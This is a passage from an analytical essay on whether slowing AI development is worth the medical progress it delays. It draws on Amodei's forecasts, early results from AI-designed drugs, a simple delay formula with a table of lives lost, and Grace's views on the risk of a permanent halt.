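No AI will end all deaths on its first day, for reasons Amodei explained in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system cleverer than Nobel Prize winners, and asks what would still slow them down. Cells take time to grow, experiments on animals can take months, and studies of people take years. Many experiments must also run in sequence, because each depends on the result of the last. Biologists often lack clean data, which more intelligence does not supply. Trials also involve bureaucracy that he considers partly unnecessary.

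He still expects AI to make research about ten times as fast. He argues that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that scientists could often have made them earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. If a lack of cleverness caused the delay, AI could shorten delays like it. He predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, but is very skeptical that AI could bring 100 years of progress in a single year.

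Early AI-designed drugs give some evidence about which stages of drug development take the most time. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target in the body and to design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Going from the target to a drug candidate took only about 18 months. The company began its first full safety trial in people in early 2022, and by the time it published results from 71 patients in 2025, testing in people had taken twice as long as finding the drug. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. These results are promising, but the groups were small, and a larger trial still has to show whether the drug helps patients live longer or better.

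Other results have been mixed. In May 2025, Recursion, another company that finds drugs with AI, dropped its treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. In December, the drug company Takeda reported success in two large trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists had designed using physics software and machine learning. In a 2024 review, Jayatunga and colleagues found that drugs discovered with AI had passed 21 of 24 first-stage trials, which mainly test safety, but only 4 of 10 second-stage trials, which start to test whether a drug works and which ordinary drugs pass about as often. These samples are very small, and all of these drugs came from tools far weaker than the system Amodei imagines.

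He replies that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. He thinks regulators should arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months. Better drugs would not speed up every trial, though. Ageing takes decades, so researchers testing a treatment for it would first need a reliable way to measure ageing over a shorter time.

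As with any slow rollout, bottlenecks make delay cheaper only if some of the work continues in the meantime, and ordinary medical research would. Let research move at *s* times today's speed during the slowdown and *a* times today's speed once powerful AI arrives. A delay of *d* years then makes cures later by

*d* × (1 − *s*/*a*) years.

With Amodei's tenfold acceleration, powerful AI would make a year of progress at today's speed in about five weeks. A one-year slowdown in which research continued at today's speed would therefore delay cures by about 11 months. If laboratories and trials limited powerful AI to doubling the speed of research, the delay would be six months.

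Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about the risk of extinction expect very capable AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. If they are right, *a* is low and a year's delay does little harm. They can't easily argue that AI is too slow to be dangerous and also that every month without it means millions of deaths that it could have prevented. They could still worry about delay if AI sped up medicine much more than anything dangerous, but the opposite seems more likely, because cyberattacks aren't limited by how fast cells grow.

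### Slowing general AI while medicine continues

The formula also shows that gradualists could reduce the losses from a slowdown by raising *s*. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could keep using the present ones. She thinks those models alone could transform science and medicine, because people have hardly begun to use them.

The table shows what would be lost in a one-year slowdown, assuming AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths (an invented figure). Research speeds are given as multiples of today's speed.

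| Research speed during the slowdown | Research speed with powerful AI | Cures come later by | Lives lost | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.8 months | 28 million | 0.34 points |
| 3 | 10 | 8.4 months | 22 million | 0.26 points |
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | 16 million | 0.19 points |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 months | 8 million | 0.09 points |

Even the figure in the top row is less than half of the upper bound. If present models could triple the speed of medical research, using them fully during the slowdown would save about six million more lives than leaving research as it is.

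Under Amodei's waiting period, Anthropic has promised only that it will not use a new model to improve future models for 14 days, so the promise does not stop a biologist from using the model on the first day. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. A company could use a new model only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. Company scientists would also have to wait, though they could keep using the previous model.

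A longer slowdown would be harder to confine to AI research. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a specialised system can be very useful in biology and do little else. But Amodei expects his tenfold acceleration to come from more general AI that does everything biologists do, including planning experiments and telling people how to run them. An AI that could run a biology laboratory could probably run much of an AI laboratory as well, so a limit on general capabilities would delay it. Such an AI might also help someone make a biological weapon, one of the dangers that pacing is meant to give people time to prepare for.

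Selective slowing can preserve some of the benefits a slowdown would lose, but probably not most of them if Amodei is right about where the cures will come from. Governments could preserve more by paying for work that powerful AI would need anyway, such as collecting better biological data, training people to run trials, and building factories for new medicines. They could also let the sickest patients try new drugs early, as some already do. These measures would shorten the wait for cures whether or not anyone slowed AI.

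### Could a slowdown become permanent?

Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveying AI experts about their forecasts, thinks people worry far too much about slowing AI for too long. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) calls the stakes of regulating too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little. She adds that badly designed rules will very often do harm by slowing AI more than anyone intended, which she also considers the smaller error. She says openly that she wants the public to understand the costs of unchecked AI development.

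"Minuscule" is too strong if only people now alive count, since up to 62 million of them could die in one unnecessary year of delay. But she is right that unnecessary delay is the smaller error, because extinction would kill as many people as 134 years of deaths at the present rate. A law with a one in ten chance of preventing extinction could delay AI for 13 years and still save more lives than it lost, even if each year of delay led to 62 million deaths. Her claim about bad rules is less secure. Some rules could make AI more dangerous without slowing it much, for example by moving development to less careful countries, a failure Bostrom lists.

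Grace also sees little risk that a halt would last extremely long. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as good as its supporters say, people will not forget about it. But she finds the opposing view so strange that she admits she may be missing something.

She may be missing that a halt can last for decades without anyone forgetting the technology. In 1973, the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The ban was still in force in 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to lift it. Amodei lists supersonic flight among the technologies that rules and misplaced fears have held back. Most adults alive today would die before a 52-year ban on AI ended, even though it would not be permanent. But AI companies and their customers would push much harder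 against a ban than airlines ever did, and any country that left the agreement could gain a large advantage. So a ban that long seems unlikely unless something goes badly wrong first.

Even a small chance of a permanent halt would make a delay considerably harder to justify. Suppose AI is the only way to end ageing, so that a permanent halt would deprive everyone now alive of the long life they could have had. A 1 per cent chance of such a halt is then as bad as a 1 per cent chance of extinction, again leaving out future generations. A year's delay that carried this risk would have to cut the risk of extinction by 1.75 percentage points instead of 0.75.

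That chance depends heavily on the form of the slowdown. A 60-day wait after each new model ends by itself, while Casar and Sanders intend their ban to last. Safety thresholds fall somewhere in between. A company can move on once it meets them, but a threshold nobody knows how to meet would work as a ban. The expiry rule suggested for the long reflection would also suit a halt of several years, since patients waiting for a cure could argue their case at each renewal.
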